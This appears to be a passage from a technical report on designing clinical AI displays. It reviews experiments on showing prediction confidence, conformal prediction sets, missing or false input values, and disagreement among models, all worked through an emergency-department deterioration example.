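The tasks also limited how large the effect could be. A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" counted equally, so the decision threshold was 50%. Someone with no evidence beyond the model's should accept every prediction, whether the model gives it 55% or 95%. In the income experiment, the model was right in 75% of the cases and people on their own in 65%. People were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so a statement that made them distrust its least certain predictions could not help.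 When the model was confident, they mostly agreed with it already.

A display of confidence is more promising when the person has information that the model lacks. In the income experiment, researchers tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status and telling participants that it was missing. The extra fact had no clear effect, but it was of little use for prediction, since leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, people and the AI had the same information. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI, so the other 141 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

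These experiments probably understate how much a well-calibrated probability could help in an emergency department, for two reasons. A doctor may notice that a patient cannot finish a sentence, which is better evidence than one more fact from a census form. One kind of mistake is also worse than the other, so the doctor should act differently at 15% and at 25% even if he knows nothing beyond the model's estimate. However, the experiments don't show that doctors would use the probability well.

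People may also need help to recognise when their own judgement is better. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment in Berlin. Showing the model's uncertainty did not improve the joint performance of people and AI compared with showing recommendations alone. Another group also received guidance on what people and the AI system could each do. They were better at keeping their own answer when it was right, and joint performance improved "to some extent". This fits the explanation above. The doctor can see from an uncertain prediction that the model may be wrong, and the guidance helps him judge whether he is likely to do better.

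### Labelling data and model uncertainty

The source of the uncertainty should matter for the same reason. A person who has seen many similar cases can do better than the model under model uncertainty, but data uncertainty limits anyone working from the same record as much as it limits the model. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people treat the two kinds differently.

Participants estimated the price of a house from four facts, saw a price range from a simulated AI and could then revise their estimate. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

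weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate)/(advised price − first estimate),

where the advised price is the middle of the range. Someone who first says $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and moves to $350,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw ranges extending 3% to 90% either side of the AI's estimate. Half had learned that the width came from data uncertainty and half that it came from model uncertainty. People gave less weight to wider ranges, which was sensible because the middle of a wide range was further from the true price. Which explanation they received made no significant difference.

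The second experiment, with another 80 people, compared a range alone with a range plus a separate label for each kind of uncertainty. The average weight was 0.475 without the labels and 0.446 with them, again not a significant difference. Among people who saw the labels, the weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, but neither kind reduced it significantly more than the other. In an exploratory analysis, people with labels more often rejected the advice completely when data uncertainty was high.

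Participants had to pass a test on the meaning of the terms before starting, so confusion about the words is an unlikely reason. The task is a more likely explanation, because most people know little about the price of an unfamiliar house, whatever the source of the AI's uncertainty, and participants could not collect more evidence. An emergency doctor, by contrast, could order a test for a missing value or call a specialist about an unusual patient.

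*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. In its experiment, 240 people used AI predictions of health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing neither, and data uncertainty reduced it more. The experiment had three times as many participants as either Karlsruhe experiment, so it could detect smaller differences, but the tasks also differed. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because data uncertainty limits the person as well as the model and so gives less reason to abandon the model's prediction than model uncertainty of the same size.

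Relying less on a prediction helps only when the person's own judgement is better than the machine's, so neither group's results show that the displays improved people's estimates. Asrzad and colleagues also found that people were slightly more satisfied with the system when it showed uncertainty, but this doesn't mean that they made better decisions.

In the Karlsruhe experiments, people moved much less towards the middle of the range when their first estimate was already inside it. This is another way to misread an interval. If the AI values a house at $100,000 and gives a range of 90% either side, almost any guess will fall between $10,000 and $190,000, so falling inside the range is very weak confirmation. Similarly, a doctor who guessed 8% and then saw "4–35%" might feel confirmed, although the interval also contains risks far above his threshold.

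### How conformal prediction builds a set of answers

A reader shown probabilities has to decide which answers are still plausible. Conformal prediction uses a fixed rule to choose them. It produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which works with any trained model that gives each answer a score or probability. Suppose a model estimates which of three infections a patient has, and the hospital wants 90% coverage.

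1. The hospital collects calibration cases, here 99 recent patients whose diagnosis doctors have since confirmed and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, the software calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 95%, the score is 0.05. If the model gave it only 10%, the score is 0.90.
3. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (number of cases + 1) × coverage, rounded up. With 99 cases this is 100 × 0.90, so it takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80.
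4. For a new patient, the software keeps every diagnosis whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

Suppose the model gives the woman in the emergency department probabilities of 0.62 for pneumonia, 0.27 for a urinary infection and 0.11 for meningitis. The set contains pneumonia and the urinary infection, because only those reach 0.20. Another patient with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 would have a set of one, and a patient with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would have a set of three. The size of the set therefore roughly indicates the model's uncertainty. But if there were eight possible answers, each with a probability of 0.125, none would reach 0.20 and the set would be empty.

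The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients. The score of her true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (exactly 90% if no two scores are equal). In that case, it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the diagnosis. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model gives low probabilities to many true diagnoses, which raises the threshold score and makes the sets longer.

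In the last step, Cresswell and colleagues keep only scores below the threshold, while Hullman and colleagues also keep scores equal to it, as in the example. The difference is usually negligible, but if a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, many scores can exactly equal the threshold, and excluding them could reduce coverage below 90%.

### What 90% coverage promises

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have common symptoms and 100 have unusual ones. If the lists contain the true diagnosis for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they achieve 90% coverage overall, but coverage is 95% for the common cases and 45% for the unusual ones. A doctor who sees an unusual patient and reads "90% coverage" will trust the list too much. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may also fail among cases that receive long lists, which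 are often the cases where the doctor most needs the guarantee.

For the same reason, a reader should not take 90% as the probability that this patient's list is right. The model estimates a combined probability of 0.89 for the woman's two diagnoses. A patient with probabilities of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19 would also have a list of two, but with a combined probability of 0.81.

The promise is also an average over possible samples of calibration cases, and a hospital uses only one sample. With 99 cases, the hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, so it could easily be 86% or 94%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

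A change in the patients can do much more damage. If the hospital opens a transplant unit or moves the software to a clinic with sicker patients, the new cases come from a different population and the counting argument no longer holds. Suppose the software keeps its threshold of 0.80, but the true diagnosis scores above that for 25% of the new patients. Coverage is then 75%, while the screen still shows 90%. Staff may see nothing wrong, because the model can give an unfamiliar patient a probability of 0.97 for a mistaken diagnosis and list only that diagnosis, which looks reassuring. The hospital therefore needs separate checks for unfamiliar cases.

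The coverage guarantee also no longer holds when researchers select the cases by hand. Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier human experiment because the researchers had deliberately chosen images for which the model's first answer was wrong or the set was small, so the stated coverage no longer applied to the sets participants saw.

### How people use prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or chose the category of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list on calibration data and did not show participants the model's probabilities or its ranking of the answers.

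| Task (possible answers) | Model's first answer correct | True answer among top three | True answer in conformal set | Average size of conformal set | Gain from conformal over top three (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions (10) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names (10) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown a fixed list of three answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. The conformal sets contained the true answer slightly less often than the fixed lists, so the gain must have come from their varying length. The advantage was largest when the set had only one answer. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

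In a follow-up, the researchers used a less efficient procedure for the emotion task, which increased the average list from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% accuracy of people who always saw three answers. Designers who raise the coverage to be safe also make the lists longer, and may lose some of the benefit.

On two of the tasks, however, people with conformal sets did worse than the model's first answer alone. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, while the model was right 67.2% of the time. The set omitted the true answer in 8.2% of cases, so in about a third of all cases people chose a wrong answer even though the set included the right one. The model had an advantage because it had learned from comments labelled in the same way as the test. But the participants could not see which answer it favoured, and choosing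 that answer every time would have raised their accuracy by 8 points.

In the object task, by contrast, even people without help were more accurate than the model, and the sets improved their accuracy further. This again fits the idea that a display is most useful to people who can contribute something of their own. But people with sets tended to do worse than people without help on some kinds of object, including batteries and buckets, which the model recognised poorly.

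Participants chose an answer from the conformal set at a rate close to its stated coverage, for example 95% of the time when the coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues take this as a sign that the sets' varying lengths may help people see when to trust them. This is weak evidence, because people could match the average rate and still reject sets that contained the correct answer.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared conformal sets with a single prediction and with a fixed number of top predictions. On easy images, people shown conformal sets were no more accurate than people shown the other displays, and sometimes less so. Conformal sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for other unfamiliar images, because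 the conformal guarantee covers only cases from the same population as the calibration data.

### The case against showing only a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set does not show which of its answers are more credible. For the patient with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.27, pneumonia is more than twice as likely as a urinary infection. For the patient with 0.41 and 0.40, the top two diagnoses are almost equally likely, yet both doctors see a list of two. Calibrated probabilities make it fairly clear how a rational person should decide, even if that person has private evidence or knows that the calibration is imperfect, but a set alone does not.

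Hullman and colleagues do describe an ideal reader who could use a set properly. This reader knows how often each diagnosis was correct when a particular set appeared in the past. If 65% of earlier patients with the set "pneumonia, urinary infection" had pneumonia, 25% had a urinary infection and 10% had neither, the reader could use those figures as probabilities. Hullman and colleagues use this reader to calculate the lowest loss anyone could achieve with the sets. A doctor would need a table of these past results to get close to that loss, and a hospital with such a table could simply show the probabilities.

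The set also doesn't reflect how much harm a missed diagnosis would do. Suppose that missing meningitis does 19 times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it. Treatment is then justified above a probability of 1/(1 + 19) = 5%, and the woman's probability is 11%. Yet the set omits meningitis because 0.11 is below the cutoff of 0.20. A doctor who reads the set as "everything worth considering" would miss the diagnosis that most needs action. Raising the coverage might bring meningitis back, but it would also add unlikely and harmless diagnoses to other patients' sets.

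Blackwell's result implies that an ideal reader who already has the probabilities gains nothing from a set computed from them. The arguments for sets are practical. A short list takes less effort to read than 20 probabilities, and it includes the right answer at the stated average rate even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Cresswell and colleagues show that a list of varying length is better than one that always has three answers. They did not compare it with a ranked list that included calibrated probabilities, and a hospital would need that comparison before leaving the probabilities out.

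### Requirements for the display

For a yes/no risk, the evidence supports showing a calibrated probability of the outcome that matters, along with the group it refers to and the decision threshold. The woman's screen could show "15 of 100 patients with similar records deteriorate within 24 hours; consider a monitored bed from 20 of 100". The hospital should check the figure against outcomes in its own patients before showing it. No experiment covered here found a reliable advantage for dots, needles or distributions, so the hospital can choose the simplest format that its staff read correctly. It should round finely enough to distinguish 16% from 24%. If it adds a word or colour to mark the level of risk, that label should change at the threshold and the number should stay visible.

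A range should be labelled with what it covers, because an interval from small changes to the inputs can look identical to an interval for the patient's true risk. It belongs on the main screen when part of it lies beyond the threshold and the doctor can do something to narrow it. The screen should then name the action. "A high lactate could raise this to 24 of 100; result pending" is easier to act on than "10–24%" or "high data uncertainty". The Karlsruhe results give little reason to expect readers to draw the right conclusion from the name of an uncertainty type.

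When there are several possible answers, the display should rank them and show their probabilities, even if it uses a conformal set to keep the list short. Any diagnosis whose probability is above its own treatment threshold should stay on the list, so the woman's doctor would see meningitis at 11%. The screen should present coverage as a record of past performance and state where and when the calibration cases were collected: "the list included the final diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients in this department last spring". The hospital has to repeat the calibration when its patients or its model change.

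The Berlin experiment also supports adding a short note on what the person can judge better than the model. For the woman with the fever, the note could be "the model has no information about her breathing or appearance". This is a single experiment with a limited effect on joint performance, so a hospital should test the note with its own doctors before relying on it.

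## Disclosing missing evidence

The model has no information about any patient's breathing, and a fixed note on the screen can disclose that gap. The woman's missing lactate result is different because the model normally uses lactate, but the laboratory has not reported hers yet. Evidence completeness is how much of the model's intended input was present, current and valid for this case. To deal with a gap, the doctor needs to know why the evidence is missing and whether it could change his decision.

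### Why evidence is missing

The table shows five reasons, with an example of each from the emergency department.

| Reason | Example | What the software holds | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Nobody has weighed her | An empty field | Weigh her, if it matters |
| Not yet available | Her lactate sample is in the laboratory | An empty field | Wait, or phone the laboratory |
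| Out of date | Her last kidney test was three weeks ago | An old value | Repeat the test |
| Invalid | The oxygen sensor slipped off her finger | A false value of 0% | Replace the sensor and read it again |
| Outside what the model can read | A scanned letter describes an earlier admission with sepsis | A document, but no input field for it | Read the letter and allow for it himself |

A program that looks for empty fields will find the weight and the lactate but miss the rest. The old kidney result and the false oxygen level both look like measurements, and the model has no field for the letter. (A language model that answers from documents has a similar gap when its search misses a source.)

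To find old values, the software needs a separate time limit for each input, because a pulse from three hours ago is out of date in an emergency but a blood group from three years ago is still good. Invalid values can be harder to find. Software can reject an oxygen level of 0% as impossible in a living patient, but it can't reject a false 0 for the number of earlier hospital admissions, because many patients have had none.

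### Filling in the missing value

The way software imputes a missing value can considerably change the risk it displays. Suppose, using simpler figures than those in the decision record, that the woman's lactate is either normal or high. Among patients whose other values match hers, 20% have high lactate. Her risk of deterioration is 8% if her lactate is normal and 43% if it is high.

The simplest method is to fill in a fixed value. If the software assumes a normal lactate for everyone, the screen shows 8%. That is her correct risk if the result comes back normal, but of 100 patients like her whose screens show 8%, 15 will deteriorate (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 43 = 15).

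Filling in the average lactate of similar patients doesn't produce 15% either. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a common type that adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then converts the total into a probability p. The log-odds are −2.44 for a risk of 8% and −0.28 for 43%. At the average lactate they are

0.8 × (−2.44) + 0.2 × (−0.28) = −2.01,

which corresponds to a risk of about 12%. The risk at the average lactate is lower than the average risk because probability does not rise in a straight line with the log-odds.

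The software can also use a second model to estimate her lactate from her pulse, blood pressure and temperature, which is better than giving every patient the same value. But if the second model returns only the most likely value, it will return "normal", which is four times as likely as "high", and the screen will show 8% again.

To include both possibilities, the software can draw several plausible values at random, according to how likely each one is, and run the model on each. With 20 draws, about 16 runs give 8% and about 4 give 43%, for an average of 15%. With only five draws, there is a 33% chance (0.8 to the power of 5) that none is high and the screen shows 8%. With 20, this chance is about 1%. When a single test has only two possible results, the software can calculate the average directly, but random draws are more practical when several inputs are missing.

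The 15% is enough for an immediate decision, but when the result arrives, her risk will be either 8% or 43%. Filling in any single value hides these two possibilities, and so does averaging several draws if the software discards the separate runs.

Imputation can also distort predictions for patients whose lactate was measured. Suppose the developers filled gaps in the training data with 1.5 mmol/L. Half of the patients recorded at 1.5 had a real measurement and a risk of 8%, and the other half had a filled-in value and a risk of 15%. The model would learn a risk of 11.5% for all of them. A separate input marking filled-in values would let the model distinguish the two groups.

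### The value of the missing test

We can calculate the value of the lactate test the same way we did for a test with a range of 5% to 25%. If the doctor acts on 15%, the expected loss is still 0.60. Now suppose he gets the lactate result first.

- If it is normal, he keeps her under observation, with an expected loss of 4 × 0.08 = 0.32.
- If it is high, he intervenes, with an expected loss of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.

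The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.37. The test therefore reduces the average harm by 0.23 units, so it is worth waiting for if the delay does less harm than that.

The whole saving comes from high results, because a normal one leaves the decision unchanged. For a patient who is now below the 20% threshold, each possible result that would raise the risk to some value r above 20% saves

chance of that result × (4r − (1 − r)) = chance of that result × (5r − 1).

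For the lactate this is 0.2 × (5 × 0.43 − 1) = 0.23, as before. For a patient already above the threshold, only results that bring the risk below 20% matter, and each saves the chance of that result × (1 − 5r) by avoiding a needless intervention.

The screen should show that the lactate result is missing. If it warned only that "some data are missing", the doctor might weigh the patient or repeat the kidney test instead, and miss this benefit.

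### When absence is itself informative

The calculation used a 0.2 chance of a high lactate. That chance depends on why the result is missing. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so patients without one are usually less ill.

Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with the same recorded values as the woman, doctors order a lactate for 500, and 100 of the results are high. They see no reason to test the other 500, of whom only 10 would have had a high result. The chance of a high lactate is then 20% for a patient whose test is pending and 2% for a patient with no test ordered. If a given lactate result implies the same risk in both groups, the risk of deterioration is 15% for the first patient and 8.7% for the second. The value of the test also falls tenfold, from 0.23 to 0.023, so a screen that prompted doctors to order every missing lactate would cause many unnecessary tests.

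A model can learn this pattern if the developers give it an input for "no lactate result", and its predictions may improve. But those predictions depend on the habits of the doctors in the training data. If the laboratory's computer fails, every lactate result is missing, and the model may predict 8.7% for patients whose risk is 15%. A low prediction may also lead a doctor not to order the test, and the missing result keeps the prediction low. For both reasons, the software needs to distinguish "not ordered" from "ordered but not reported". HL7's codes for absent data can record a similar difference, but only if the program that runs the model uses them.

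### How people neglect what is absent

Two classic sets of experiments suggest that people often fail to allow for missing information, so even an experienced doctor may not notice the missing lactate unless the interface points it out.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied the problem in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. A fault tree divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one had branches such as a weak battery and a defective fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw a version without several main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

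If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all of those failures to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics moved only about half as many as they should have, and people without their experience did worse. The mechanics knew about these causes but still underestimated them when the diagram left them out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes they aren't shown, may be unsure what "all other problems" includes, or may trust the tree to be complete. Each would be a reason for a screen to name the missing evidence instead of referring to "other factors".

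In the car experiments, the diagram did not point out what was missing. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether it helps to tell people that they are seeing only part of the evidence. In the first experiment, 137 students read about six legal cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Some students had too, while others had read only one side's arguments or none. The instructions for each case reminded them that the jurors knew more than they did.

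On average, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who had read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. The arguments added no facts to the background everyone had read, so students could have worked out much of what the other side would argue.

Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who saw one-sided evidence gave slightly narrower ranges than those who saw both sides (10.4 votes against 11.1), when their ranges should have been wider. Their predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available evidence is, and one side's arguments are more consistent than both sides' together. A doctor might become too confident in the same way when a patient's available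 results are all reassuring.

Asking people about the missing arguments reduced the bias. In a later experiment with 149 students, half first rated whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker. They seem to have known roughly how strong it would be but not to have considered it until asked.

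The participants were students predicting votes, so the effect may differ in size for doctors. Still, the experiments suggest that a general reminder ("this prediction uses incomplete data") may do little, and that a specific question on the screen could work better, such as "If her lactate were high, would you still keep her under ordinary observation?" The bias was largest in closely balanced cases and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. If the same is true of doctors, they will neglect a missing test most often in patients near the threshold, where its result is most likely to change the decision.

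### False zeros in a child welfare tool

Neither set of experiments involved a machine prediction or an expert's real decisions, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study both. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool to help workers at its child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would later have to leave home, it labelled an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

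The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned 0. The tool had therefore calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the correct inputs would have produced. Most were equal or close, but some were much too low or too high. The tool was designed to show no score when it had too little information, but a false zero can pass such a check because the field is not empty.

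Workers partly compensated for the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Their choices also look reasonable given what investigators found. Among the investigated cases in this band, more than half of those with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

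Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled as mandatory, and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates.

The study can't separate workers who noticed that a score was wrong from workers who gave the scores little weight. Someone who ignored the score and judged each case from the call and the family's records would also investigate more of the underestimated cases. The workers did not ignore the tool altogether, because the share of high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced it.

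De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to the original records, which still contained the correct history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff might depend on it more. The tool showed none of its inputs, and the study does not establish whether showing them would have helped. A worker might have seen "0 previous referrals" for a family with a long history and reported the fault, or might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

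The hotline workers could find the true history in another system. An emergency doctor has less protection, because no other system holds a lactate level that the laboratory has not measured.

### Recent designs that name the gap

In an invented case that illustrates the CURE-AI framework, the software reports what evidence is missing. A 65-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease arrives at a hospital with mild confusion. The software estimates a high probability of raised blood sugar but gives no prediction, because a metabolic panel (a group of blood tests) is missing and the patient's glucose monitor is not synchronised. It prompts the clinician to order the panel urgently and synchronise the monitor.

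Under Zikos and colleagues' rule, the software requests all missing data when model uncertainty exceeds a limit set by the hospital. It doesn't check whether the data could change the decision, so for a patient with a missing lactate and a missing weight it would request both, even if her weight made almost no difference.

The rest of the case shows how the calculation based on the decision threshold can undervalue a test. The software requested the panel to assess blood sugar, but the results reveal that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the hospital's rules then require a different dose of insulin. The panel's main benefit was to this treatment decision, which a calculation that considered only the blood sugar prediction would have ignored.

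Clinicians have also described how they want to receive warnings. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants wanted a short summary inside the software they already used, with more detail on request. Some AI experts suggested pop-ups when a clinician uses a model outside its intended scope. Clinicians disagreed about this. Some feared that people would tire of the pop-ups and stop reading them, and expected the same to happen with general disclaimers.

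The interviews were mainly about information on a model as a whole, such as its training data and accuracy. They suggest that a message about a missing test should be brief and specific, but they only show what clinicians say they want, which may not be what helps them decide. Zikos and colleagues propose testing their design in a simulation on past health records and then in a study with clinicians.

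### Comparing three displays

Suppose the deterioration model uses 20 inputs, and three of the woman's are missing or out of date. The table shows how much each one alone could change her 15% risk.

| Item | Her risk once the value is known (chance) | Expected harm saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, pending | 8% (0.8) or 43% (0.2) | 0.23 |
| Kidney function, three weeks old | 13% (0.8) or 23% (0.2) | 0.03 |
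| Weight, never recorded | 14% (0.5) or 16% (0.5) | 0 |

A completeness percentage, such as "85% complete", takes little space but doesn't help the doctor decide what to do. It would rise to 90% whether a nurse weighed the patient or the lactate result arrived, although only the lactate is likely to matter. Some readers might also mistake 85% for the reliability of the prediction. The percentage is more useful to the staff who maintain the software. If average completeness fell from 95% to 70% overnight, they would know to look for a broken connection. They would also need to track the share of zeros for each input, since the fault in Allegheny County would not have changed completeness.

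A doctor could act on a list of missing items, such as "kidney function, lactate, weight", but he would have to work out which item mattered. At the end of a night shift, he might deal with the easiest one or ignore the list.

A list ranked by expected harm prevented would put the lactate first. It would recommend a new kidney test only if the test did less than 0.03 units of harm, and it would leave the weight out of the main display. The ranking has to be specific to the patient. Lactate may be the model's most important input on average, but if a patient's estimated risk is 1%, even a high result may leave her risk well below the threshold.

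The ranked list is the best of the three in principle, but it needs the most from the software. To calculate the chances in the table, the hospital needs a good model of what the missing results are likely to be, and it should check that model against results that arrived later. Ranking items one at a time can also miss combinations. Either of two high results might raise the risk to only 19%, while both together raise it to 30%, so each test would appear worthless on its own.

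Even a good ranking includes only the model's inputs. The scanned letter about the earlier sepsis would not appear, and readers may assume the list is complete, as people did with the fault tree that had missing branches. The fixed note about evidence the model never uses should therefore stay next to the list. None of the studies above compared the three displays, so the case for the ranked list rests on the arithmetic and the experiments with missing information.

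### Requirements for missing evidence

The software should never use 0 to mean "unknown", and it should treat expired values as missing. When it has to impute a value, it should average the results over the plausible values, taking into account why the real one is missing, and keep the separate results.

The main screen should name a missing item if knowing its value is expected to prevent more harm than getting it would cause. The message should include the reason it is missing, its possible effect on the prediction and the next step. For the woman, it could be "Lactate pending since 01:50. Risk is 8% if normal, 43% if high. Check the result before deciding on a monitored bed." Other missing items can go in a second layer that the doctor can open.

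If the recalculated risk crosses the threshold when the result arrives, the software should alert the doctor, who may otherwise keep acting on the 15% he saw at 02:10.

Doctors should also keep access to the original records, and the model's inputs should appear next to the prediction so that doctors can check them against those records. The hospital should run a trial to check that the display does not discourage doctors from opening the records, the risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues raised. The same trial could test whether asking doctors what they would do if a result were high makes them more likely to wait for it.

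## Showing disagreement among models

Two models given the same complete record can still predict different risks for a patient. In the earlier example, five models gave the woman with the fever predictions from 4% to 35%. Suppose instead that four of them predict 5% and the fifth predicts 55%. The doctor's screen, which shows only the average, again reads 15%. Showing him the disagreement could help, depending on what caused it and how people react to such displays.

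### Where disagreement comes from

The five models may be copies of one design. Developers often make several copies that differ only in their random starting values or in the sample of patients used for training. The copies tend to agree about common kinds of patient and to differ about rare ones, because the training data constrains predictions about rare patients less. Their disagreement is therefore a rough sign of model uncertainty.

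A hospital may also use models from different vendors, and their estimates may differ because the models predict different things. If one predicts deterioration within 24 hours and another within 48, estimates of 10% and 16% can both be right. The software should rule out such a difference before it reports a conflict.

In other systems, the disagreement is between parts that analyze different data. For example, one part may analyze the chest X-ray and another the blood results. If the X-ray is clear but the blood results are alarming, the two parts should disagree because the patient's evidence is mixed, and neither part is necessarily wrong.

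Finally, developers usually have many models to choose from that are about equally accurate overall but differ on individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls this predictive multiplicity. To measure it, researchers take the most accurate model they can find and collect every model whose error rate is higher by no more than a small margin, ε. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) calls this collection the ε-level set. Two measures describe how much the choice within the set matters:

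- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose decision would change if the developers replaced the best model with one other model from the set.
- Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one model in the set.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* applies these ideas to COMPAS, a dataset on whether US defendants reoffended. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

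Models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree often because they can be wrong about different people. When two models make yes-or-no predictions, they disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they disagree about 17 people in 100, and the first is right about 9 of those and the second about 8, their accuracy differs by only one percentage point. Since one model is wrong in every disagreement, their accuracy limits how often they can disagree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree about at most 20 people in 100, and two that are each right 98% of the time can disagree about at most 4.

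This limit helps to explain a result in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examined several medical tasks. Models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patient. Models with more capacity to learn disagreed less because they were more accurate. Disagreement affected some patients much more than others, so a hospital could show warnings only for those patients.

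Counting only the cases where models give different yes/no answers can miss conflicts that matter. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models give the same yes/no answer for every case, but their probabilities for one case are 9.3% and 40.0%. With the emergency department's threshold of 20%, the first estimate would support observation and the second would support a monitored bed. The paper's method therefore lets users decide how large a difference counts as a conflict.

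### Measuring disagreement about one patient

Discrepancy and ambiguity describe a whole population, but a doctor needs to know how much the models disagree about one patient. The table compares four measures for three sets of outputs, each averaging 15%.

| Five outputs | Range | Outputs above the 20% threshold | Entropy due to disagreement | Most harm that settling the conflict could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
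| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15% | 0 points | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6, 25, 35% | 31 points | 2 of 5 | 0.062 | 0.20 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 55% | 50 points | 1 of 5 | 0.126 | 0.35 |

The range is the easiest to understand, but it depends only on the two extreme outputs, and adding models can widen it but never narrow it. It also doesn't show whether the models support different decisions. Outputs between 30% and 90% have a range of 60 points, yet all of them support intervening.

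The share of outputs above the threshold does reflect the decision, but not how far each output is from the threshold, so an output of 21% counts the same as one of 90%. As a result, the second set in the table is the most divided by this measure, while the third is the most divided by the others.

The third measure divides the entropy of the average prediction into two parts. With natural logarithms, as in the earlier entropy formula, the unit is the nat. For the outputs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 55%, the calculation has three steps:

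1. The average prediction is 15%, and its entropy is −(0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.85 ln 0.85) = 0.423 nats. This is the total.
2. Each output has its own entropy, 0.199 nats for a prediction of 5% and 0.688 for 55%. The average of the five is (4 × 0.199 + 0.688)/5 = 0.296 nats. This part would remain even if we knew which model was right.
3. The difference, 0.423 − 0.296, is 0.126 nats before rounding. This is the part due to disagreement.

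With five outputs of 15%, the total is still 0.423 nats, but each output has the same entropy as the average output, so the disagreement is zero. Researchers often treat the average entropy as data uncertainty and the disagreement as model uncertainty. However, the disagreement measures only the model uncertainty that appears as differences among these five models. If none of them was trained on transplant patients and all five give such a patient 15%, the measured disagreement is still zero.

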